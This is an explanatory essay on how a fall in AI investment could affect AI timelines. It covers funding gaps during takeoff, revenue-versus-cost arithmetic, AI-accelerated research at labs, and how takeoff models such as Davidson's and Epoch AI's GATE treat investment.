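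- **Brains.** Among humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 extra IQ points. If that relationship continued, a brain ten times larger would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so this suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude.
- **Long tasks.** A model might learn some tasks from examples that take seconds, while others need examples that take months. If the first 20% of tasks are the short kind and the rest include the long kind, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.
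- **Practical difficulties.** Companies may find it hard to fit AI into part of a job. They might then use little AI until it can do almost the whole job, which would make the gap smaller.

The brain comparison is particularly weak because a machine can be far better at some tasks than others. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. AI with similarly uneven abilities could automate 20% of work long before it automated the rest, as the full report acknowledges.

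The size of the gap determines how much money developers need during takeoff. Epoch AI estimates that rising budgets account for about a third of the growth in effective compute. The table shows the spending this implies if the first training run of the takeoff costs $10 billion and the share stays the same.

| Gap from 20% to 100% automation | Increase in training budget | Cost of the last training run |
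|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | about 2× | $21 billion |
| 4 orders of magnitude | about 18× | $185 billion |
| 8 orders of magnitude | about 340× | $3.4 trillion |

Investors might pay for a twofold increase after seeing a good demonstration, but they are much less likely to pay for an 18-fold increase unless the models earn a lot along the way. The wait could also be long. In Davidson's simulations, takeoff takes about three years in the median case but more than 12 years in a tenth of cases.

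A wide gap has an advantage for investors, though. If the difficulty of full automation is fixed, a wider gap means that AI reaches 20% automation sooner, so large revenue starts earlier. With a narrow gap, takeoff is short and cheap, but a funding shortfall is most dangerous because developers must spend most of the money before AI is worth much.

In the full report's toy model of how this could happen, there are 100 basic tasks, and each larger piece of work uses 90 of them. Companies can't usefully automate one of these pieces until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI masters the basic tasks one at a time in random order, it earns almost nothing until it has mastered nearly 90 of the 100, and soon afterwards it can do nearly everything.

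AI companies' experience so far doesn't fit the extreme version of this model. Amodei told Patel that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at many of its customers, but he called this a very weak test. Writing 90% of the code is far from doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which also include testing and writing memos, and even further from reducing demand for engineers by 90%. Yet companies were already paying billions of dollars for AI that did only part of the job.

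### Revenue must grow faster than cost

Even if every generation of AI is more valuable than the last, its revenue may not pay for the next one. Suppose the first generation costs 10 and brings in 5, and costs triple with each new generation. If revenue doubles each time, the gap between cost and revenue keeps growing. If revenue quadruples, it overtakes cost three generations after the first. But if the quadrupling revenue arrives one generation late, so that the first 5 comes in while the lab is spending 30, it doesn't overtake cost until eight generations after the first.

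| Generations after the first | Cost | Gap if revenue doubles | Gap if revenue quadruples | Gap if revenue quadruples but arrives one generation late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| 3 | 270 | 230 | none | 190 |
| 4 | 810 | 730 | none | 490 |
| 5 | 2,430 | 2,270 | none | 1,150 |
| 6 | 7,290 | 6,970 | none | 2,170 |
| 7 | 21,870 | 21,230 | none | 1,390 |
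| 8 | 65,610 | 64,330 | none | none |

If the units are billions of dollars, a lab whose revenue arrives on time needs $25 billion of outside money in total. A lab whose revenue arrives one generation late needs about $5.5 trillion, more than any investor could provide. The technology is equally good in both cases, and customers eventually pay the same amount for each model.

A short formula shows why a delay does so much damage. Let cost grow by a factor *c* and revenue by a factor *r* each generation, and let revenue arrive *d* generations late. Revenue overtakes cost after *n* generations, where *n* is the first whole number for which

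(r ÷ c)ⁿ > (first cost ÷ first revenue) × rᵈ

In the example, the ratio of revenue to cost rises by a factor of only 4/3 per generation, but each generation of delay cuts it by a factor of 4, so one generation of delay takes almost five generations to make up. If revenue grew ninefold per generation instead, a one-generation delay would postpone the point where revenue catches up with cost only from the first generation to the third. Steady improvement in AI therefore keeps investment going only if revenue grows faster than cost, and by a wide margin if the revenue comes late.

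A lab whose revenue arrives late can also pause its spending growth. The model that costs $270 billion eventually brings in $320 billion. If the lab spends $270 billion again on the next generation instead of $810 billion, its revenue covers its costs, and it will have needed only $295 billion in outside funding. In this example, late revenue causes a stall that could last just one generation.

In 2025, Amodei gave John Collison a version of his model-by-model example on the podcast Cheeky Pint. In his example, a lab trains a model for $100 million and earns $200 million from it the next year, while spending $1 billion on a successor that will earn $2 billion.

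Cost and revenue both grow tenfold each year, so from the second year on revenue covers only a fifth of spending, and the gap can't close until spending growth slows. He expects this to happen in one of two ways. Models may become too large to scale further, which would leave the lab with a very large and profitable business. Or they may stop improving, in which case the lab has wasted what it spent on the last model and returns to its earlier size.

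He also gave a reason to expect revenue to keep up. When he asks, drug companies often say they would pay about ten times as much for a model that works like a smart PhD student as for one that works like a smart undergraduate, and he expects the better model to cost about ten times as much to train. If this continues, each new model remains a good investment, but revenue that grows only as fast as cost never catches up with it.

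So far, Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its spending on computing. Fortune (2026) reported that its annualized revenue grew tenfold a year for three years and reached $14 billion in February 2026. Its spending on computing grew a little over fourfold a year between 2023 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Amodei doubts that tenfold revenue growth will continue. He told Patel that once a company was earning hundreds of billions of dollars, even AI equal to a country of geniuses might increase its revenue only three- to fivefold a year, though tenfold was possible. If costs triple each year, in line with his forecast for the industry's computing power, threefold revenue growth would only keep pace with them.

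### When revenue comes late

AI may have to be very reliable before customers will pay for it, so small, steady improvements in accuracy can sharply raise its value by turning a useless product into a dependable one. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time.

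Patel has had this problem with his own podcast. He has tried using AI for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, and he rates its work at about seven out of ten. He still hires people because he can teach them to improve over several months. Amodei said AI's ability to operate a computer had the same problem. Scores on OSWorld, a test of this ability, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months, but companies needed the AI to be more reliable before they could use it widely.

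But different tasks need different levels of reliability. An AI that makes occasional mistakes can draft emails but can't safely drive a car. If these thresholds are spread out, total revenue can rise smoothly even though sales of each product jump suddenly. The danger is that many jobs may require the same missing ability. Patel thinks that learning on the job could be such an ability, and he doubts that AI will change the world much without it. Amodei thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars without it, because models already contain so much knowledge and can process at once what would take a person days to read.

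Slow adoption has a similar effect. Amodei gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which an individual developer can start using immediately. A large company has to get legal and security approval, persuade its leaders to spend perhaps $50 million and plan how 3,000 developers will use it. He said such companies are buying Claude Code much faster than they usually buy new technology, but still many months later than start-ups. In the worked example, an adoption lag of half a generation delays the crossing by two generations, from the third to the fifth.

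Patel called such talk of slow adoption "cope", an excuse for what AI can't yet do. An AI can read a company's documents in minutes and share what it learns with every copy of itself. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet companies do it all the time. He argued that if AI were as capable as a person, companies would adopt it more easily than they hire people.

He also questioned whether customers were getting what they thought they were paying for, citing a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but completed about 20% less work. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, because the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. But Anthropic knows its own tools unusually well, so its experience is weak evidence of what a typical customer gains. The small savings that many companies reported to Bain suggest that other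 customers have gained much less.

The two explanations have different consequences for a stall. If Patel is right that current AI lacks something important, revenue may level off until researchers supply it, which they would have to do with less money. If slow adoption is the problem, much of the revenue from existing models is still to come. Amodei told Collison that banks and insurers could gain a great deal from AI even if it stopped improving. Labs could then keep increasing revenue during a stall, which would help them end it.

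### Who keeps the gains

AI can be very valuable without earning its developers much. Amodei told Collison that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Anthropic's Claude to write clinical trial reports, which normally took about nine weeks each. Claude wrote one in five minutes, and a person spent a few days checking it. If Anthropic charges by computing used, it gets paid for five minutes of work and Novo Nordisk keeps most of the benefit.

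Competition between labs pushes prices down further. Suppose, in the worked example, that each generation is worth four times as much to customers as the last, but competition cuts the labs' share of that value by a quarter each time. Revenue then triples with each generation, as cost does, and never covers more than half of that cost. A modest yearly loss of pricing power is enough to make a business that would otherwise fund its own growth permanently dependent on investors.

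Amodei has two reasons to think labs will keep enough of the value. He expects only three to six companies to have the money and skill to build the best models, which should limit price cutting. He also told Patel that labs could earn gross margins above 50% on serving customers, meaning the computing would cost less than half of what customers pay. But he was describing a simplified version of the industry a year or two ahead, and he leads a company that would benefit if investors believed him.

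Customers can also reinvest the value they keep. A hyperscaler that uses AI to improve its own products gains when AI is cheap, and can spend that gain on more chips. This doesn't help a lab that has no other business, but it may keep total spending on computing high even while some labs struggle.

Free or cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put a tighter limit on what labs can charge. The essay *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* argues that labs must keep releasing more powerful and expensive models, because if they stopped, open models would match theirs at much lower cost. A model's earnings depend on how soon an open model catches up. Amodei's model costs $100 million to train and earns $200 million over a year. If an equally good open model took all its customers after six months, it would earn only $100 million, just enough to cover training. If that happened after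 three months, it would earn only half its training cost.

Customers might not leave so quickly. If the drug companies are right that a better model can be worth ten times as much, last year's model is a poor substitute for the best one, even if it's free. Having the best model protects a lab only while it keeps improving its models, so the pause in the worked example becomes riskier. But developers of open models also need chips, so a general shortage of money would slow them down too.

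## The case that a market crash would change AI timelines little

According to the first two views, AI progress can't continue for long without investors' money. The third view is that advanced AI would arrive at about the same time, or only a little later, even if AI share prices collapsed.

In a 2024 newsletter post, Todd wrote that he expected a crash in AI stocks to lengthen AI timelines modestly, for instance because start-ups without revenue would struggle to raise money. If the stocks fell by half, he might expect transformative AI a couple of years later than before. He thought a crash could start simply because AI revenue failed to double in one year, even if the models kept improving. Nvidia's shares had fallen 60% in 2022, and option prices at the time of the post implied about a 15% chance that they would lose more than half their value in the next year.

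A couple of years is close to the delay that supporters of the first view expect from a funding gap, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a short delay. But Todd's estimate includes more than the effect of a funding gap.

### Delay and bad news

A crash gives a forecaster two reasons to expect AGI later. Labs have less money, so the work goes more slowly. The crash may also be a sign that AI is less valuable, or further from AGI, than people believed. In that case AGI was always further away than forecast, and the crash didn't delay it.

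In an October 2025 online debate about whether a burst bubble should change minds about AGI, one participant distinguished finance as an input to AI progress from finance as an indicator of it. The participant thought a complete collapse in funding would significantly change timelines even if AGI were technically close, because labs could no longer pay to train new models. How much the collapse revealed about AI progress would depend on its cause. AI shares could fall because of export controls on rare earths, trouble in Taiwan or one struggling company's decision to give up, none of which would be much evidence about what AI can do.

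Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. If a market crash is twice as likely when AGI comes after 2035 as when it comes by then, the forecaster should lower that chance to 33% after a crash. If a crash is only 20% more likely when AGI comes after 2035, the chance should fall only to 45%.

The person who started the debate was closer to the first case. They thought that investors were counting on productivity gains that had not appeared, and that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, had fundamental weaknesses that more computing power would not fix. Someone with that view would take a crash as strong confirmation. The other participant trusted direct evidence about models more than the market, and argued that anyone who lengthens their timelines after a collapse should also shorten them after a boom.

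*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that a bubble would show that language models aren't a quick path to AGI, because there would be no bubble if they were. But the post defines a bubble as AI companies failing to earn enough to justify their investments, and accepts that this could happen to a transformative technology if cheap open models kept prices down. A bubble of that kind could burst without providing any evidence about the path to AGI.

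Slower progress could also cause the crash. A reader of another online post suspected that the bubble would burst once AI time horizons clearly went back to doubling every seven months. Much of the slowdown would then have happened before share prices fell, so the loss of funding wouldn't explain all of it. That slowdown hadn't happened by mid-2026, when time horizons were doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

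News of a crash could justify a large change in a forecast, but the news itself does not affect the work in the labs. The case that a shortage of money would also have little effect rests on four claims: spending can survive a fall in share prices, chips already on order will keep arriving, profitable companies can take over from failed start-ups, and algorithms improve without new chips.

### Spending after share prices fall

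Todd thought hyperscalers' shares could crash without their spending on computing falling much, because their other businesses hold up fairly well in a downturn. Consistent with this, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, the year after Nvidia's slump.

Todd later said that this seemed more plausible when he wrote the post. Hyperscalers' capital spending has since risen a lot relative to their revenue, and companies now pay for much more of their computing with debt.

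Both changes leave companies less able to absorb a fall in cash. A company whose operations bring in $100 billion of cash a year can keep spending $30 billion on data centers even if that cash falls by half. If it is spending $100 billion, the same fall leaves it $50 billion short, and it has to borrow the difference while lenders are nervous or build less. By mid-2026, the largest hyperscalers' capital spending was about to overtake their cash from operations.

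Another writer expected a crisis to have at most modest effects on when dangerous superintelligence arrives. A reader raised the related objection that current timelines seem to rely on labs raising huge sums to build data centers and pay many skilled people to produce training data. The reader also suspected that investors might hold back more than makes economic sense because they want to look responsible. If so, a lab could lose its funding in a panic even though its next model would have paid for itself.

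Another reader replied that a government could pay instead. That might keep one project going, but the reader is conceding that private spending could fall. This support for the case was fairly strong in 2024 and is now the weakest of the four.

### Chips already on order

A cut in spending takes time to reach researchers. In the discussion under his post, Todd said that past investment had already "baked in" a lot of future growth in computing power. If companies cut capital spending now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new investment.

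Todd was answering a reader who thought a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. The reader argued that AI improves because investment and the number of researchers both grow exponentially, and that a crash would disrupt at least the growth in investment. Some technologies are less sensitive to investment. Apple, for example, held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so less money would hardly have hurt the iPhone. The reader had feared that lower investment would produce weaker AI, which would reduce investment again. After reading Todd's point about past orders, the reader thought this loop was less likely to slow progress significantly.

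However, the delay between ordering and using chips only postpones the effect. Suppose orders stop growing in 2027 and 2028, and chips come into use two years after they are ordered. Computing power then grows as planned through 2028 and stalls in 2029 and 2030. The labs still lose two years of growth unless they later order more than they planned.

The two-year grace period is still useful if the models trained in that time bring investors back. That probably depends on what caused the crash. Better models would reassure investors who had doubted that AI could keep improving, but would do less for those who already believed in the technology and were tired of waiting for revenue.

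Some orders would also fail. Anthropic can't easily cancel its computing contracts, for example, but a contract is worth little if the buyer goes bankrupt. Another company would probably buy or rent the chips at a lower price, so the industry would keep most of the computing power. Half-finished data centers, though, would be more likely to stay unfinished.

### Who would carry on the work

If a crash bankrupts a lab, its researchers, chips and methods still exist. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expected companies such as Google to survive in reasonable shape and have their pick of the failed labs' staff and nearly finished data centers.

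Such takeovers could protect the most advanced models even if total computing power fell. Suppose four labs each own a quarter of the chips and a crash takes half of all chips out of use. A single survivor that acquired all the remaining chips would have twice as many as any lab had before. It would also no longer duplicate three competitors' experiments. But it would have less reason to hurry, because labs now spend so much partly to keep rivals with better models from taking their customers within months.

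The commenter estimated that by 2030, a leading company that survived a crash might use 2 to 4 gigawatts of computing power for training and another 2 to 4 gigawatts to serve customers. Revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion a year should cover this, and Google had spent similar amounts on data centers for years. The commenter thought that after a crash, the best models in 2031 might have as little as a third of the computing power they would have in the optimistic case.

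Spending has since risen well beyond these assumptions. OpenAI alone was due to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a surviving company with $40 billion to $80 billion a year in 2030 would have roughly the budget OpenAI had in 2026. That is enough to keep developing advanced AI, but spending would have been roughly flat for four years, leaving it below the current trend by much more than a factor of three.

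Critics of the industry also expect useful things to survive a crash. Pluralistic's *The AI that we'll have after AI* predicts that it would leave behind cheap chips, skilled people looking for work and open models that engineers could improve a great deal. These would help people use existing AI better more than they would help anyone build much larger models, which also takes a single organization with a lot of money.

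How long it would take to make up a threefold loss of computing power depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. At Epoch AI's central estimates, better algorithms and cheaper chips together multiply effective compute by about 15 a year even if spending doesn't grow, enough to make up the loss in about five months. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's range, it would take about a year.

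### Better algorithms on the same chips

Epoch AI's central estimate is that better algorithms contribute almost twice as much to the growth of effective compute as rising spending does. A lab that could no longer afford more chips would therefore keep making progress as long as its researchers kept improving their algorithms.

In software-only acceleration, AI systems would improve AI algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would then find the next improvement sooner. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. If that began during an investment stall, the stall might delay AI progress very little.

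Whether the process speeds up depends on two things. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Research also requires experiments, which means training many models to see which ideas work, and experiments need chips. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes *d* times as much research as the one before. On a fixed number of chips, a doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, and this multiplies the speed of research by 2ᵃ. The value of *a* is 1 if only thinking matters and 0 if only experiments matter. Then

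time for the next doubling = (d ÷ 2ᵃ) × time for the last doubling

Progress accelerates if 2ᵃ is greater than *d*. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that each later one takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before.

| Doubling | Months if only thinking matters (a = 1) | Months if thinking and experiments matter equally (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 12.7 |
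| 3 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 15.2 |
| Total | about 37 | about 68 |

With the same AI and the same chips, progress speeds up in one case and gradually slows in the other. Nobody knows the value of *a*. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which makes acceleration more likely. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the most important improvements show their full benefit only at large scale. If so, small experiments will miss them. Good judgment can replace some experiments. In a test at Anthropic, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reported that its choice matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

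AI systems that do research also run on chips. If a lab has to give up half its research chips, it loses half of these AI researchers as well as half its experiments, so every doubling in the table takes twice as long, even if progress depends only on thinking and not on experiments. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI fully takes over its own development and computing power is the only limit on the pace of progress. Once a lab can copy its researchers, it is limited by chips, so a shortage of money to buy them could slow progress more than it does today.

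### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the share of AI research and development that AI does. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work at the company in August, up from about 1% early in the year, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

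The 26% is a share of the work, estimated from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and does not measure the speed of research. If the work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time for everything else, research would go 2.7 times as fast. If people had to spend a long time checking Claude's work, the gain could be much smaller than either figure. A contributor to the discussion of *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* guessed that having AI write half of Google's code might raise the company's productivity by only 10%, since writing code is one step in shipping a product.

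METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how fast Anthropic was progressing. Its staff worked there for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

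The main evidence was a combined score on many benchmarks, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

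Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, or 1.3 times if the all-developer figure is right. Even at the lower figure, AI would add about a third to the earlier pace of progress, and rising spending accounts for about a third of the growth in effective compute. If benchmark progress tracks effective compute, AI assistance could therefore roughly offset a plateau in spending and keep progress at its 2024–25 pace. Progress would still be slower than in forecasts that assume the faster pace of 2026.

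But this assumes that AI would help as much if labs stopped getting new chips, and METR did not observe a lab in that position. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic's computing power was growing quickly throughout the period, and its AI researchers had more chips for their experiments each month. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

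Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in November 2026 that AI helping to improve its successors was a major factor in how good the Gemini 4 models were and how quickly they came out (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. AI was helping researchers design models, generate training data and find errors, but Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process ran without people.

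His remarks are an executive's judgment, and he gives no measurement of the speed-up. A lab can also release several versions of a model quickly without improving its best model any faster. And if improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be doing much of the work while progress only keeps to its old trend. In that case DeepMind would already need AI's help to maintain its pace, and that help would do little to make up for a shortage of chips.

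The effect of a crash therefore depends heavily on its timing. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Chips that labs have already ordered would keep arriving through 2027, so a crash early that year might come too late to prevent this automation. But the estimate extends less than a year of data, and the tasks that Claude doesn't yet lead may be the hardest to automate. If automation takes until 2030, labs will have put those chips to use long before then and will need money for more.

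## Why most takeoff models leave out falling investment

An investment crash in 2027 could affect takeoff very differently from one in 2030. A takeoff model would be the natural way to compare them, but the best-known models specify how spending grows and include no clear way for it to fall. That omission was reasonable for some of the questions the models were built to answer and less so for others.

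### Spending that follows a trend

Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, uses comparisons with brains and other biological systems to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI. It then projects when someone could afford that much computing. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's best guess is that spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows by 3% a year.

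Computing power per dollar also doubles every 2.5 years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, so all three terms of the growth identity start out about equal. Effective compute grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year at first and by 0.26 once spending reaches its ceiling. Growing by four orders of magnitude takes 11 years at the first rate and 15 at the second.

In Bio Anchors, the ceiling is the closest thing to an investment stall, but it comes late. Davidson guessed that the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $4 billion, in line with Cotra's projection. If spending doubled every 2.5 years from then on, it would reach the ceiling of about $200 billion around 2044. The ceiling also depends only on the size of the economy, not on investors' opinions or AI companies' revenue.

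Cotra's trend looks slow today because training budgets have been growing 3.5-fold a year, which is as much as her trend grows in four and a half years. But a company that started on the trend and grew that fast for one year could then freeze its budget for three and a half years before the trend caught up. So a forecast of slow, steady growth can be right on average even if spending booms and then stalls.

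Later forecasters used faster trends. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year through December 2027 and that the leading company's share of it will grow 1.5-fold a year, so the company's computing power will grow about 3.4-fold a year. Assuming steady growth is easier to defend over such a short period, because companies had already ordered many of the chips.

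In December 2025, the same forecasters released *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which starts from the trend in AI time horizons and adjusts it for AI's help with research and for changes in inputs such as computing power. They warn that these inputs won't keep growing at the same rates forever, and name investment as one possible limit, along with chip production, recruiting and energy.

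That warning, though, is about slower growth rather than a decline. A shortage of electricity could slow growth by forcing companies to build fewer new data centers than they wanted. A shortage of investors could also slow growth, but it could go further and push spending below the previous year's level.

This matters for the model's results because in some of its simulations AI's self-improvement fizzles out, and reaching superintelligence then takes more computing power. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his own median forecast from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible data shortages. The allowance for unknown flaws might cover a market crash, but it can't show how much difference a crash would make.

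### Spending that jumps once

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind his takeoff forecasts, spending on AI grows at one rate before "wake-up" and a faster rate after it. Wake-up is when governments, technology companies and investors recognize how valuable advanced AI could be. Davidson's best guess is that this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He estimates that each 1% of tasks is worth $0.5 trillion a year, so such AI could add about $3 trillion a year to world output.

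The labor and equipment devoted to chip research then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the number of people improving algorithms grows by 25% instead of 20%. The budget for the largest training run grows by 97% a year at first, which multiplies it by about 2.6 each year because Davidson uses continuously compounded rates. Most of that growth comes from using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. When that share can't rise any further, the budget's growth drops to 22% a year, which doubles it about every three years.

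Davidson describes no way for wake-up to reverse. It depends on what AI can do, and AI in the model doesn't lose abilities, so the higher growth rates remain once it has passed 6%. The training budget stops rising faster than the economy when it reaches about 1% of world output, but AI can usually do all cognitive work before then.

He thought that after wake-up the world would be short of chips, not of people willing to pay for them. He therefore treated "dollars spent" as roughly the number of chips the world could make, and looked for evidence of how fast an industry can expand:

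| Evidence | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole chip industry | 6–18% |
| Revenue of the chip manufacturer TSMC | 14–29% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% |
| Time needed to build a chip factory | 14–35% |

He chose 22% based on these comparisons, and said he would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%. All four are about expansion. Munitions production also fell steeply when the war ended and governments stopped ordering, but that fall wasn't relevant to his question of how fast the world could produce chips if it tried as hard as possible.

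Davidson acknowledged what this leaves out. In a footnote, he said the money could come from AI companies reinvesting revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations. He modeled neither in detail and only tried to "ballpark the overall rate of investment growth." Elsewhere, he called his assumptions about investment before and after wake-up "hacky."

Spending in his model does respond to world output, but not to AI companies' revenue. If AI raises world economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, growth in the training budget also rises by four percentage points. Training budgets would grow just as fast if drug companies and banks kept every dollar that AI earned them, so no funding gap, however large, can hold back spending in the model.

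Since 2023, training budgets have grown faster than Davidson expected them to grow even after wake-up, although nobody has shown that AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. This suggests a different kind of wake-up, in which investors act on what they expect AI to do. Companies keep the AI models they have already trained, but investors' expectations can fall. A takeoff model with this kind of wake-up would need to allow for such a fall.

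### One planner for the whole world

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), released by Epoch AI, goes further than the other models in explaining why anyone invests. It describes a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary equipment and buildings, AI chips, chip research and software research. The planner also splits computing power between training AI and running it.

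In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how much automation each amount of computing will bring, so nothing that happens later can surprise the planner or change the plan. The plan consists of five decisions for each year, typically over 160 years, and the program adjusts these 800 or so numbers together until it can't improve the plan any further.

GATE does contain the physical side of a spending cut. Each year, the compute stock changes as follows:

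change in compute stock = (investment in chips × computing power per dollar) − computing power lost as chips wear out

In GATE, the stock would shrink if investment fell far enough, but the planner has little reason to cut investment. Expanding quickly also costs extra, so building steadily is cheaper than rushing and then stopping.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They explain that AI could take over much of the work people are now paid for, so it is worth investing an enormous sum up front to reach full automation sooner.

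In GATE, the planner makes most of its AI investment long before AI produces much, and households fund it by consuming less. In the real world, someone would have to persuade investors to fill a funding gap of many trillions of dollars.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's post announcing the model, put the first year's investment at nearly $20 trillion and cited this as an example of the model's "unrealistic predictions". In its guide, Epoch AI recommends using GATE to study general patterns and warns that the model's numbers are much less reliable. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why real investment was so much lower than the model's figure, though they took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little.

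### Whether bad news can reduce investment in GATE

GATE has two optional features that make the planner more cautious. One makes it underestimate the return on research, for example by a factor of ten, to reflect that a company gets only part of the benefit of its research because competitors learn from it. On its own, this feature barely changed the first year's investment.

The planner also never corrects the mistake, because it follows its initial plan even as research turns out better than expected. Erdil and colleagues considered letting the planner make a new plan every year, but decided it would take too much computing for the first release. Yearly planning wouldn't have produced a reversal anyway, because all the surprises would have been good.

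The other feature is more relevant to a stall, because it makes the planner unsure what computing will achieve. The planner considers several possible links between computing and automation. One leads to full automation, and each of the others is identical to it up to some ceiling, such as 30% of tasks, where more computing stops helping. As AI automates more tasks, the planner rules out the ceilings it has passed and updates the rest:

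chance of full automation now = original chance of full automation ÷ total original chance of all the links not yet ruled out

For example, suppose the planner starts with a 25% chance of a ceiling at 30% of tasks, a 25% chance of a ceiling at 60%, and a 50% chance of no ceiling.

| Share of tasks AI can automate | Ceiling at 30% | Ceiling at 60% | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
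| Between 30% and 60% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Above 60% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Erdil and colleagues mainly want to study the economic effects of reaching AGI, so they assume that the link leading to full automation is always the true one. The ceilings make the planner cautious at the beginning, but it never hits one, so its confidence can only rise.

Potlogea and Ho tried a version with a 50% chance of a ceiling at 30%. Together with the underestimated return on research, this reduced the first year's investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. After that, the planner gets only good news about automation. The paper mentions that "disappointments" could change how much the planner invests, but the simulation's rules don't allow any. Bad news about automation therefore can't make investment fall in GATE, although investment could still fall for other reasons, such as the planner having already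 built most of what it needs.

Falling investment looks fairly easy to add. If the 60% ceiling were real, the planner's confidence in full automation would rise from 50% to 67% when AI passed 30%, then drop to zero as soon as more computing failed to bring more automation. After that, there would be little reason to pay for a larger training run. The program already keeps a separate plan for each set of links that fits the evidence so far, so it must have a plan for this case, even though it never simulates the case.

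Even then, only a permanent limit on the technology could cause the reversal. The planner would not react if AI worked perfectly but its developers' revenue arrived two years late.

### Reasons for leaving reversals out

Davidson wanted to know how long takeoff lasts once it has begun, and he thought wake-up would very likely have happened by then. Investors would hardly ignore AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Leaving out a loss of investor interest makes sense for that question, because a stall in the next few years would mostly come before takeoff and delay its start.

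However, people also use these models to forecast dates. Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than the date Bio Anchors gives for the same computing requirements. He attributes about two years of that difference to faster growth in spending. A forecast of a date has to cover the years before takeoff, when AI companies depend most on outside money. A long takeoff would also leave time for a recession.

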